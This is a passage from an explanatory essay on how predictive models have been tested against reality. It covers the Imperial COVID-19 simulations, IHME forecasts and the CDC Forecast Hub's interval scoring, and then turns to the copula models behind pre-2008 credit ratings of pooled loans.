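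The most controversial result in Report 9 is that adding school and university closures to the best mitigation package increases deaths. The package alone reduces deaths by about 49 per cent. With the closures, the reduction falls to about 30 per cent, which amounts to roughly 100,000 more deaths. Rice and colleagues reproduced this result and found that it occurs because closures suppress the first wave so well that few young people become immune. When the measures end after three months, the virus returns and reaches older people just as their own protection ends.

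In the suppression runs, by contrast, school closures prevent tens of thousands of deaths, because the measures return whenever cases rise. The mitigation result therefore depends on the government lifting its restrictions on schedule and on no vaccine arriving in time. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre worried that people would take the findings on closures out of context and apply them to the wave then spreading through universities.

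*Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, a later modelling analysis of 74 countries, used the closures that governments actually imposed between 2020 and 2022. Its median estimate for the UK is that closures increased COVID-19 deaths by 7 per cent, the least favourable result of any country in the study. This gives the mechanism some support, but the evidence is only agreement between two simulations, because no one observed what would have happened in the UK if schools had stayed open.

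### Varying the inputs

In 2021 another team, also working for the Royal Society's initiative, studied how much uncertainty about the inputs affected the results. CovidSim has 940 input parameters, many of them irrelevant to COVID-19, such as settings for vaccination. With advice from Imperial, the researchers examined 60 and kept the 19 that most affected the number of predicted deaths. They gave each a range of values based on data or expert opinion and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios.

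Three inputs accounted for between half and two thirds of the variation in predicted deaths: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before people with symptoms isolate. The last two describe human behaviour, about which Imperial had the least evidence in March 2020.

The researchers measured amplification by comparing the spread of the results with the spread of the inputs, each as a percentage of its average. The results varied three times as much as the inputs in the stricter scenario and twice as much in the looser one. A 10 per cent uncertainty in the inputs would therefore make the death toll uncertain by 30 and 20 per cent respectively. Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The average of the 3,000 runs was almost twice that, and a few runs gave five or six times as many.

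In both scenarios, simulated deaths rose too slowly at the start. In the stricter scenario they stayed well below the UK's recorded deaths, and even the looser scenario matched the record poorly. The researchers had fixed the reproduction number at 2.4 in one scenario and 2.6 in the other to study the remaining inputs. Their result therefore agrees with that of Rice and colleagues, because no reasonable adjustment of the other 19 inputs made up for a reproduction number that was too low and an epidemic that began too late.

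Britain didn't follow either scenario exactly, so the mismatch can't be blamed on the program alone. The researchers also point out that Imperial never claimed its inputs would match the deaths of the following months. They criticize how the results were presented. An official who saw only the single run for the looser scenario might expect 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, although the same program with other reasonable inputs can reach that total in less than 200. With a range of results, ministers could have seen how little time they might have.

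### Why nobody can score the 510,000 deaths

By 1 July 2020 the first wave had killed roughly 48,000 people in England, less than a tenth of the number in the unmitigated projection. The difference does not show whether Imperial exaggerated, because the projection was for a scenario that never occurred, in which the government imposed no measures and nobody changed their behaviour.

Ferguson and colleagues had called this case unlikely. They thought people would very likely change their behaviour without a government order, as they had during outbreaks of SARS and Ebola. The projection also helped prevent the outcome it described by adding to the pressure for a lockdown.

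A standard textbook equation shows how much depends on that behaviour. In a population where everyone mixes evenly, the share z that eventually catches the disease satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R × z)

where R is the reproduction number at the start and e is about 2.718. Suppose that frightened people reduce their contacts by some percentage and keep that up for the whole epidemic. The table applies the equation to 65 million people with a fatality rate of 0.9 per cent.

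| Voluntary cut in contacts | R | Share infected | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 88% | 510,000 |
| 20% | 1.92 | 77% | 450,000 |
| 40% | 1.44 | 54% | 320,000 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 31% | 180,000 |
| 60% | 0.96 | Epidemic dies out | Few |

Nobody knows which scenario Britain would have followed without a lockdown. People might have stayed at home in large numbers when hospitals filled up, and gone out again when the news improved. Any estimate of the deaths that the lockdown prevented depends on which scenario is assumed, and the deaths recorded under lockdown can't be used to identify the right one.

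Researchers can test some parts of the simulation. Rice and colleagues put mortality at around 1 per cent, close to Imperial's 0.9. The simulation's starting reproduction number was too low. A survey of people's contacts gave the first evidence on whether strict measures would bring the number below 1. SPI-M-O put it at 0.6 after the lockdown, with a range of 0.3 to 0.9, in a paper of 1 April published by the UK government. The survey was small and left out everyone under 18, and the lockdown was stricter than the measures in the simulation.

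Imperial also projected that infections would rise again once the measures ended, with a new peak later in 2020. Infections did rise that autumn, and England went into a second lockdown. This is weak evidence for CovidSim in particular, because almost any epidemic model would predict the same for a population in which nine out of ten people had not yet caught the virus. Forecasts of deaths over the next few weeks are a fairer test because they can soon be checked.

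### The inquiry and the 23,000 deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported in November 2025 on the government's decisions, and its chair, Heather Hallett, called the response "too little, too late". According to the inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and restrictions short of a lockdown, if introduced sooner, might have made it shorter or unnecessary. The inquiry rejected the criticism that the lockdown was a mistake, because all four governments of the UK had received "clear and compelling advice" to impose it. But it also found that they had paid too little attention to the lockdown's effects on work, vulnerable people and children, and had no plan for ending it.

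Hallett thought SAGE had provided high-quality advice under great pressure, but she was more critical of how its groups worked together. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, told her that links between the modellers and the behavioural science group were "non-existent initially". This was a serious gap because the simulated death toll depends strongly on behaviour. The two groups were separated again during the mpox outbreak of 2022.

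Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), by contrast, argue in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* that statistics presented to the public tended to overplay the risk from the virus and underplay the risks of the measures against it. People can easily exaggerate the danger of the virus by quoting a projected death toll without saying that it assumes nobody reacts to the epidemic. The slow simulated epidemic, however, understated the danger.

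The inquiry's best-known number came from a model. According to the inquiry's summary, modelling "has established" that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* dates the modelling to 2021. Ferguson, who had been a leading adviser on the lockdown decision, also supplied this estimate of the deaths caused by delaying it, in his evidence to the inquiry.

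The size of the estimate depends on how fast infections were growing between 16 and 23 March. In the simplest calculation, deaths after a lockdown are proportional to the number of infections on the day it starts. If infections doubled every three and a half days that week, starting a week earlier would have prevented three quarters of those deaths. If they doubled once, it would have prevented half, which is close to the estimate of 48 per cent. If people had already changed their behaviour enough to stop infections growing, the extra week would have made little difference. Rice and colleagues thought that cases had been doubling about every three days earlier in March, so the estimate implies that the advice of 16 March and people's own caution had already slowed the epidemic considerably.

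After receiving a complaint, the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees the UK's official statistics, raised the wording with the inquiry in February 2026 in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (Humpherson, 2026). The inquiry's secretary, Connah, conceded in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive and did not reflect the uncertainty in all modelling. The full report had said only that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. He also wrote that the academic paper behind the number had not made clear that it allowed for voluntary changes in behaviour during the week before the lockdown. The regulator had to confirm that point with Ferguson.

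Connah maintained that the correction did not affect the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives, because the finding rested on all the evidence rather than on one model. He is right that this conclusion is much more secure than any estimate of the number of lives, since an earlier lockdown starts from fewer infections in any model as long as infections are growing. The number depends on how people behaved during one week, which researchers can only reconstruct. The inquiry had eight more reports to publish when Connah wrote, and he said that it had introduced stronger checks on the statistics in their summaries.

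## Short-term COVID-19 forecasts and the project that scored them

On 26 March 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington in Seattle, released a COVID-19 model it had built to help nearby hospitals plan for beds and ventilators. Its forecasts were some of the most widely cited American ones that spring. They covered the next day as well as the next four months, so outsiders could start testing them almost at once.

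Three days later, President Trump extended the national distancing guidelines to 30 April. Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus task force coordinator, told reporters that her team had reviewed 12 models and then made its own estimate from reported cases. She said IHME, working separately, had "ended up at the same numbers", according to the transcript in IHME's *Our COVID-19 forecasting model* (2020).

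On 31 March, officials projected 100,000 to 240,000 deaths with strict distancing. NPR (2020) reported that they gave no details of their own calculation and discussed IHME's model instead. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020), experts believed that IHME's projection of 38,000 to 162,000 deaths was a main source for the official range. But the White House (2020) briefing transcript shows that Birx also credited modellers at Harvard, Columbia, Northeastern and Imperial, who had estimated 1.5 to 2.2 million deaths without any measures. She used IHME's model mainly for the timing of the epidemic. The extension therefore probably did not depend on IHME alone. IHME's model had been public for three days when Trump announced the extension, too little time for outsiders to test its forecasts properly.

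### A bell curve for daily deaths

Many epidemic models, including Imperial's CovidSim, simulate how people infect one another. IHME's first model left out infection and fitted a curve to recorded deaths. The team distrusted case counts because testing varied so much from place to place, and considered deaths better recorded. IHME's technical appendix, *CurveFit Tool and Analyses* (2020), gives this formula for the death rate on day t:

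daily deaths = (p × α / √π) × e^(−α² × (t − β)²)

Here p is the eventual death toll relative to population, β is the day of the peak, and α determines how quickly deaths rise, with no separate parameter for how quickly they fall. The formula squares the distance from the peak, t − β, so it gives the same result ten days after the peak as ten days before it. Half of all deaths therefore come before the peak.

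Suppose a state's deaths peak at 100 a day and α is 0.1. The table compares the bell curve with an epidemic in which deaths rise the same way but then take three weeks to halve.

| Days from the peak | Daily deaths, bell curve | Daily deaths, slower fall |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 2 | 2 |
| −10 | 37 | 37 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| +10 | 37 | 72 |
| +20 | 2 | 52 |
| +30 | 0 | 37 |

Nearly 900 people die after the peak if deaths follow the bell curve, and about 3,000 if they follow the slower fall. Data up to the peak can't show which will happen. The slower fall is roughly what we would expect if distancing reduces the reproduction number to 0.8 and each infection leads to the next after 6.5 days. There is no reason for deaths to fall as fast as they rose, because distancing changes how fast the virus spreads.

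While deaths are still climbing, many bell curves fit the data about equally well. IHME therefore estimated the timing or height of each state's peak partly from places that had already peaked, at first mainly Wuhan. The team counted the days between a state's death rate passing 0.31 per million and its adoption of distancing measures. Under one weighting, a day with one of four measures in force counted as 0.67 of a day, a day with two as 0.334, and a day with three or four as zero. Six days with one measure and three with two would count as a delay of about five days. In its 5 April update, IHME (2020) drew on seven more places where deaths had peaked after distancing.

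The technical appendix describes the rigidity of such curves as an advantage because it makes forecasts more stable. But many real epidemics had flat or lopsided peaks. By late April the team was adding together up to 13 copies of a state's bell curve, with peaks two days apart. The sum can form a plateau, but the last copy peaks only 12 days after the original estimate, and forecast deaths then fall as steeply as they did with a single curve.

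### How often the intervals missed

With each forecast, IHME published a 95 per cent prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome 95 times in 100. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared these intervals with the deaths that Johns Hopkins University recorded in each state. The table gives the results for forecasts made one day ahead.

| Forecast for | States inside the interval (%) | Fewer deaths than the interval (%) | More deaths than the interval (%) |
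|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 27 | 47 | 26 |
| 31 March | 33 | 16 | 51 |
| 1 April | 24 | 37 | 39 |
| 2 April | 49 | 29 | 22 |
| 17 April | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 May | 45 | 47 | 8 |

On the first four days, reported deaths in between 51 and 76 per cent of states fell outside an interval that should have missed about 5 per cent. Irregular reporting may explain some of the misses, since 30 March was a Monday and states often report weekend deaths late, but an interval for reported deaths has to allow for that. More recent data did not help much. For 1 April, the interval forecast three days ahead contained the reported deaths in 43 per cent of states, compared with 24 per cent for the one forecast the day before.

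The intervals were too narrow partly because IHME had calculated them as if the bell curve were the right shape. In early April, IHME began to base them on the model's errors in predicting deaths that had not been used to fit it. More states' death counts then fell inside the intervals, but Marchant and colleagues found that the intervals had become much wider and the central predictions no more accurate. On 17 April every state's count fell inside, although about one in twenty should have fallen outside.

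*A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) tested several models on New York State. For 45.7 per cent of the original IHME model's predictions up to 14 days ahead, the actual value fell outside the 95 per cent interval. A University of Texas model had the same problem, and its share of misses rose from 14.6 per cent one day ahead to 67.5 per cent 14 days ahead.

Epidemiologists objected to the method as well as the results. In *Caution Warranted*, Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) urged care in using the model to predict the pandemic's course. KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed* reported that critics found the model misleading for the public and policymakers, with results that kept fluctuating.

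### The new model and the distancing assumption

On 22 April IHME projected 67,641 American deaths by 4 August, and its next update raised the figure to about 74,000, as GeekWire reported. On 4 May IHME (2020) raised it again to 134,475, with a range of 95,092 to 242,890. The new projection combined the fitted curve with a model of disease transmission, which could represent changes in movement, testing and distancing rules, and could produce a second rise in deaths. IHME attributed the higher projection to growing contact between people as states reopened. But it changed the method at the same time, so readers can't tell from the two totals how much of the increase came from the reopening.

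The new version did badly at first. Marchant and colleagues found that its forecasts for 4 May, which they count as three days ahead, mostly overstated deaths, and that its next-day forecasts for 2 May had only 45 per cent coverage.

In *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, the philosopher Schroeder (2021) defends IHME's original model against the charge that it failed. In early April it projected about 60,000 deaths in the first wave, but by the end of May 107,000 people had died. Schroeder argues that this does not prove the model wrong, because IHME's website described the results as projections "assuming full social distancing through May 2020". The projections assumed that states without stay-at-home orders, school closures, business closures and travel limits would impose them within a week, and many never did. Germany, with about a quarter of America's population, had 9,000 deaths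 in its first wave, so 60,000 was not an absurd estimate for a country that took such measures.

Schroeder concedes that IHME itself encouraged the misreading. Its director, Christopher Murray, answered critics by saying, "We were willing to make a forecast." Schroeder also faults the White House for citing the model to support a shorter extension with much weaker measures than the model assumed.

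His defence works for the total but not for the next-day forecasts. Most people who die tomorrow caught the virus weeks ago, so a governor's decision this week to order or refuse a closure can't explain why tomorrow's deaths fall outside the interval.

### The Forecast Hub

In early April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Any team could submit forecasts, whatever its method. By May 2022 the Hub had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

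*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest description of the Hub's procedures. Teams submitted forecasts every week, in one format, to a public archive that recorded the date. For weekly deaths they gave 23 quantiles, numbers that the outcome should fall below with stated probabilities from 1 to 99 per cent. The quantiles form a median and 11 intervals. The Hub announced in advance that it would judge the forecasts against the Johns Hopkins data. Teams filed or changed 230 of the 3,555 evaluated submissions more than a day after the deadline, and for these they had to state publicly that they were correcting a coding mistake and had used no later data.

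The organisers added two forecasts of their own. One, the naive baseline, uses last week's deaths as its median forecast for each coming week and bases its margin of error on past weekly changes. It contains no epidemiology, so a team whose forecasts are no more accurate has added nothing useful to last week's count.

The other is an ensemble, which combines all eligible submissions. At first the Hub averaged the teams' values at each quantile, but in July 2020 it switched to the median. Suppose five teams put the upper end of their intervals at 90, 100, 110, 120 and 900 deaths. The average is 264 because of one extreme forecast, while the median is 110. CDC used the ensemble in its official communications.

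### Scoring an interval

Counting how often intervals contain the outcome is not enough, because a team could always succeed by making them enormous. The interval score, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, adapted to epidemic forecasts, penalises both width and misses:

score = width + (2 / miss rate) × distance outside the interval

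The miss rate is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the interval. For a 95 per cent interval it is 0.05, so each death by which the actual count falls above or below the interval adds 40 points to the score. Lower scores are better.

| 95% interval | Score if 100 people die | Score if 50 people die |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 20 + 40 × 40 = 1,620 | 20 |
| 20 to 110 | 90 | 90 |
| 0 to 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

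The narrow interval scores best if 50 people die and very badly if 100 do. If these were the only possible outcomes, it would score better on average than the interval from 20 to 110 only if the chance of 100 deaths were below about 4.4 per cent. The score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

The Hub used the weighted interval score, which combines all 11 intervals and the error of the median. It multiplies each interval's score by half its miss rate, so the 1,620 above becomes 40.5 and the 90 becomes 2.25. A miss then adds the number of deaths by which the outcome fell outside the interval. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls this score the field's "de facto standard". The Hub converted the results into relative scores that adjust for difficulty, so that it could compare teams that had forecast different weeks and places. The baseline has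 a relative score of 1.

### Results for deaths

Cramer and colleagues evaluated 28 models, including the baseline and the ensemble, over 79 weeks from late April 2020 to October 2021. Eighteen beat the baseline. The table shows some results for forecasts one to four weeks ahead.

| Model | Outcomes inside 95% interval (%) | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 90 | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 93 | 0.63 |
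| IHME (later model) | 59 | 0.79 |
| Baseline | 88 | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 31 | 1.37 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 87 | 3.17 |

The ensemble had an error 39 per cent lower than the baseline's and was the only model that beat the baseline in every location, although it was rarely the best for any single forecast. IHME's later model also beat the baseline comfortably, but its intervals were still far too narrow. The Hub needed more than coverage to judge a model. In the last row, 87 per cent of outcomes fell inside the model's intervals, yet its overall error was more than three times the baseline's.

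Even the best forecasts were least reliable during waves, when they mattered most. Models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95 per cent intervals contained fewer than 80 per cent of outcomes. Error was about 76 per cent higher for forecasts made four weeks ahead than for those made one week ahead.

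The evaluation was not fully independent, because its authors included the Hub's organisers, CDC staff and many of the forecasters. But they could not rewrite old forecasts to suit the results, and they published the data and code, so outsiders can repeat the scoring.

### Results for cases

Forecasts of new cases would be more useful than forecasts of deaths, because cases rise earlier. They are also harder to make, because teams can use recent cases to predict deaths but have no equally good early signal for cases.

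*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level, and 11 beat it nationally. These counts do not support the abstract's claim that most case forecasts were better than the baseline. The Hub ensemble beat the baseline at both levels, but fewer than half of observed case counts fell within the 95 per cent intervals as cases rose in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves.

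When cases were rising or falling quickly, the baseline scored better than most teams, even though it always predicts no change. It did so because its intervals were wider, while most teams had made theirs too narrow.

One team, LNQ-ens1, outperformed the Hub ensemble on most measures. It combined three machine learning models and chose their weights by hand each week. However, it stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, so its record excludes some of the hardest forecasts.

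CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021 because the Hub's routine scoring had shown that they failed repeatedly during surges. In the last set it posted, reported cases fell outside the ensemble's 95 per cent interval in most places at every range from one to four weeks. The same weakness had been visible in November 2020, when reported cases fell inside the ensemble's intervals in fewer than half of states even one week ahead, but CDC kept posting the forecasts for another year.

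### The hubs in 2025 and 2026

The COVID-19 hub is still running, but now forecasts hospital admissions. In June 2025 it also began accepting forecasts of the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19, according to CDC's *Behind the Model*. CDC's influenza project, FluSight, started in 2013, and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) now has a hub too. ACCIDDA, an American disease-modelling centre, includes the ensembles from all three in its situation reports.

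In early December 2026, 43 groups contributed 53 eligible forecasts to FluSight. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* warns that the ensemble may not reliably predict rapid changes, the same weakness that the COVID-19 evaluations had found. The forecasts also depend on data from hospitals, and CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2025) cautions that low reporting rates could make them less valid.

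A forecast can reflect uncertainty accurately and still be of little help to a hospital. CDC's *COVID-19 Hospital Admissions Forecast* predicted about 6,000 national admissions for the week ending 9 August 2025, with a likely range of 3,000 to 8,000. The latest count was 4,700, so the range included both a fall of about a third and a rise of 70 per cent. A manager deciding whether to hire extra nurses would not know which to prepare for. *When are predictions useful?* (Marshall, Parker and Gardner, 2024) proposes a version of the interval score that accounts for how precise a forecast must be for a particular use.

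### What scoring could not test

The Hub started too late to inform the first policy decisions. Trump extended the distancing guidelines before it existed, and its forecasts began too late to cover the spring rise in deaths in many places. The first ensemble forecast appeared in June 2020, and case forecasts began in July. A permanent hub could start collecting forecasts sooner in the next pandemic, but in the first weeks no team would have a track record of forecasting the new disease.

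It is also hard to tell from the scores why a model did well. Four of the seven best individual models for forecasting deaths used extra data, such as people's movements, and three did not. Teams changed their methods over time and often described them only briefly, so Cramer and colleagues could not isolate the effect of any one feature.

Scoring forecasts of next week's deaths also cannot test claims about policies that nobody tried. The Hub asked for forecasts of what would happen, allowing for whatever governments might do. Schroeder points out that a governor deciding whether to close businesses needs a projection for each option, and only the one for the chosen policy can be compared with what happens. For example, Schroeder calculates that if IHME's early model was right, America's failure to adopt strict distancing led to about 47,000 deaths by the end of May 2020, the difference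 between the 107,000 actual deaths and the 60,000 projected under strict distancing.

A model's good forecast score is weak evidence that the model can predict the effects of a policy. The naive baseline beat most teams at forecasting state-level cases, but it contains no information about what closing a school or a business would do.

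## Credit ratings for pooled loans before 2008

Credit rating agencies may wait decades to find out whether their ratings were accurate, whereas forecasters of COVID-19 deaths learned within weeks whether their intervals were too narrow. The agencies publish opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay, on a scale from AAA (Aaa at Moody's) down to D, and investors call anything rated BBB or higher "investment grade". *CDOs and the Financial Crisis* (Wojtowicz, 2012) reports that an AAA from Standard & Poor's (S&P) meant a chance of default of at most 0.36 per cent over ten years. At that rate, about one bond in 280 defaults in a decade, so several years without a default are almost no evidence that the ratings are accurate.

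Before 2008, S&P, Moody's and Fitch gave top ratings to most of the bonds, by value, that banks made from mortgages and other loans. Banks and pension funds bought these bonds largely because of the ratings. By early 2009, S&P had downgraded about a third of the American mortgage-linked bonds it had rated AAA between 2005 and 2007.

### From a pool of loans to an AAA bond

Suppose a bank pools 100 loans of $1 million each and sells claims on the repayments. Each claim, called a tranche, takes losses only after the tranches below it are used up. The bottom tranche absorbs the first $5 million of losses, and the middle or "mezzanine" tranche absorbs the next $15 million. The senior tranche, worth $80 million, loses money only if total losses exceed $20 million.

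Each loan has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting, and for simplicity lenders recover nothing from a loan that defaults. The pool will lose $5 million on average, regardless of when the defaults happen. But the safety of the senior tranche depends on default correlation, the tendency of borrowers to default at the same time. If the loans default independently, the chance that more than 20 default is less than one in ten million. If either all of them default or none do, there is a 5 per cent chance that the senior tranche loses everything.

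Mortgage-backed securities are made from pools of home loans. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of other debts, such as company loans or bonds. Some CDOs held mezzanine tranches of mortgage-backed securities, and bankers sliced these tranches again to produce new AAA bonds.

### The one-factor Gaussian copula

Real borrowers fall between the two extremes, and the agencies used versions of a model called the Gaussian copula to estimate where. A copula is a function that joins separate probabilities into a joint one. The simplest version works like this:

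1. Give each borrower a score of √r × M + √(1 − r) × U. M is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and U is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Count a borrower as defaulting if the score falls below a threshold, set so that the overall chance of default is p.
3. Choose a value of M. In a large pool, individual luck averages out, so the share of loans that default is

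N((N⁻¹(p) − √r × M) / √(1 − r))

N converts a point on the bell curve into the probability of a value below it, and N⁻¹ does the reverse. The parameter r is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores.

If p is 5 per cent, N⁻¹(p) is −1.645. In a one-in-a-thousand bad year, M is −3.09. If r is 0.05, the expression inside the outer brackets is (−1.645 + 0.691) / 0.975, or −0.98, and 16 per cent of loans default. If r is 0.30, it is (−1.645 + 1.692) / 0.837, or 0.06, and 52 per cent default. The table applies this calculation to the senior tranche, which is protected against the first 20 per cent of losses.

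| Correlation r | Defaults in a middling year (%) | Defaults in a one-in-a-thousand year (%) | Senior tranche's loss in that bad year (%) | Chance of any senior loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 16 | 0 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 0.15 | 3.7 | 31 | 14 | 1 in 80 |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 52 | 40 | 1 in 23 |

The average default rate is 5 per cent in every row. The tranche looks almost riskless at a correlation of 0.05, but at 0.30 its chance of a loss in a single year is about twelve times the chance S&P allowed an AAA tranche over ten years.

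Ordinary years provide little evidence about which row is right. A higher correlation even means fewer defaults in a typical year, because more of the defaults fall in the rare bad years. A lender whose records cover only good times could easily conclude that the loans are safe. A single bad year would be much more informative, because the chance that more than 30 per cent of the loans default in a year is about 1 in 5 million if r is 0.05, and about 1 in 70 if r is 0.30.

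Even with the right correlation, an analyst still has to estimate p, the probability that a loan defaults. Heitfield (2009) simulated this in *The Past as Prologue* for a senior tranche whose true chance of default was 0.91 per cent. The simulated analyst knew the correlation and observed an unlimited number of loans each year. With 30 years of data, nine in ten estimates of the tranche's chance of default fell between 0.34 and 1.81 per cent. With five years, the range was 0.03 to 3.50 per cent, wide enough to cover both an excellent rating and a poor one. Adding more loans per year does not narrow the range, because loans in the same year share the same economy.

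### The default history behind the correlations

Securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit records, dated only from the 1990s. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *A device for being able to book P&L*, point out that house prices had risen almost continuously since then and that there had been only one recession, which was fairly mild. Rating agencies had little evidence on how often such securities defaulted, and even less on how often they defaulted together.

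The rating agencies relied largely on judgement. In November 2001, S&P introduced a program called CDO Evaluator, which set the correlation between two asset-backed securities from the same sector, such as subprime mortgages, at 0.3. S&P used the same figure for two companies in the same industry.

The table above, where a correlation of 0.3 looks cautious, covers individual loans. A mortgage-backed security contains thousands of loans, so most of their individual luck has already averaged out. Under the model, if many large, identical pools depended on one national economy, their mezzanine tranches would all fail at the same value of M, which means a correlation of 1. Real pools differ by region and lender, so the true correlation would be lower, but the figure for two companies was a poor guide to it.

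The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported that bankers had expected successful loans in one region to offset losses in another. But when the housing market declined, borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country.

The agencies' organisation made the error harder to notice. One group of analysts rated the mortgage-backed securities, and another rated the CDOs that contained them. The CDO analysts had learned their methods on company debt and changed them only modestly for mortgages.

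### Ratings in rules and mandates

American regulators were writing ratings into their rules by the 1930s. In 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. The SEC later limited money market funds mainly to securities with top short-term ratings. In 2001, bank regulators adopted the "recourse rule", which tied the capital a bank needed for a tranche to the tranche's rating. A bank had to hold $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans, but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA or AA tranches backed by the same kind of loans. The international Basel II agreement of 2004 also used ratings, and its formula for banks with their own models came from the one-factor copula.

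Private rules had a similar effect. MacKenzie and Spears report that regulation or their organisations' mandates barred many investment managers from buying anything below investment grade, or strictly limited how much they could buy. Wojtowicz adds that some pension and money market funds could buy only AA or AAA securities. These investors were especially interested in AAA tranches, which paid more than AAA company bonds. In 2006, AAA tranches of CDOs made from other CDOs often paid more than 0.5 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, while AAA company bonds paid less than 0.1 points above it.

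Ratings determined who could buy a bond and how much capital a bank needed to hold it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010) notes that most of the country's subprime and other risky "Alt-A" mortgages were held in securities, most of which were rated investment grade.

Bankers could download the rating agencies' software and test a deal before submitting it. Two of the people MacKenzie and Spears interviewed had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding assets that would still produce large AAA tranches. High yields usually come with high risk, so such a search tends to find the assets whose risk the model underestimates most. Even if a model had been accurate for an average pool, it would have underestimated the risk of pools that bankers selected this way.

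### The downgrades

Heitfield gives S&P's own count of downgrades among American mortgage-linked securities issued from 2005 to 2007. S&P had downgraded $660 billion, or 27 per cent, of the $2.5 trillion of mortgage-backed securities it originally rated AAA. With CDOs and similar vehicles included, it had downgraded $1 trillion out of $2.9 trillion, or 35 per cent. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted more than 2,000 downgrades of structured securities in November 2007 alone, 500 of them by more than ten notches on the rating scale.

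A downgrade is a change in the agency's opinion, and some of these bonds may still have repaid in full. Wojtowicz also argues that many AAA tranches would have suffered large downgrades in a recession even if their ratings had been correct. Heitfield showed why by comparing a single loan with a senior tranche that had the same overall chance of default, about 0.9 per cent. In the worst 2 per cent of economic conditions, the loan's chance of default rises to 8 per cent and the tranche's to 46 per cent. Pooling removes the risk of individual bad luck, so almost all the remaining risk comes from a general slump.

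This partly defends the models, but not how the agencies described their ratings. In 2007, S&P was still calling its ratings "a uniform measure of credit quality" across all types of debt. An investor who believed this had no reason to expect thousands of AAA bonds to fail together.

### An Aaa rating that lasted eight months

Constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs) were a newer product with no tranches. The manager of a CPDO used investors' money as collateral to sell insurance against company defaults, covering up to 15 times the amount invested. If the price of this insurance rose, the contracts already sold lost value, and the manager sold more insurance to recover the loss. The strategy relied on prices soon returning to normal. At 15 times leverage, a rise of one percentage point in the annual price of five-year insurance would wipe out roughly two thirds of the investment.

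Moody's gave an Aaa rating to a constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO) that the Swiss bank UBS arranged in March 2007. Gordy and Willemann (2010), in *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations*, calculate that the rating implied a less than 1 in 250,000 chance of default within a year. The CPDO sold insurance only on financial companies, including mortgage insurers. On 21 November 2007, its losses reached the level at which the manager had to close it and pay out whatever was left.

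They then simulated insurance prices with Moody's equations, starting on 20 March 2007. In 20 million simulated paths, prices for the three main grades of company never reached their 20 November levels at the same time. Those levels were broadly comparable to prices in 2002, so Moody's could have found the fault with a backtest on data only five years old.

Other rating agencies had seen the problem while banks were still selling CPDOs. In April 2007, Fitch concluded that the first ones did not deserve even AA. DBRS, a smaller agency, thought reasonable models could justify BBB as well as they could AAA. Both competed with the agencies they criticised, but they published their reasoning and turned out to be right about the risk.

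The *Financial Times* later reported that Moody's had found a coding error in its CPDO model in early 2007. Correcting it would have lowered ratings by up to four notches, but Moody's changed its method at the same time, and new CPDOs still received Aaa. Gordy and Willemann tried several plausible versions of the model without those changes, and the joint price rise had no measurable probability under any of them. Better verification would have caught the coding error, but showing that the model misrepresented the market required validation.

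### Adjustments outside the model

A committee of analysts at each agency made the final rating decision and could consider factors outside the model, such as the experience of a CDO's manager. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) measured how much difference this made, using one of the three big agencies' data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They do not name the agency.

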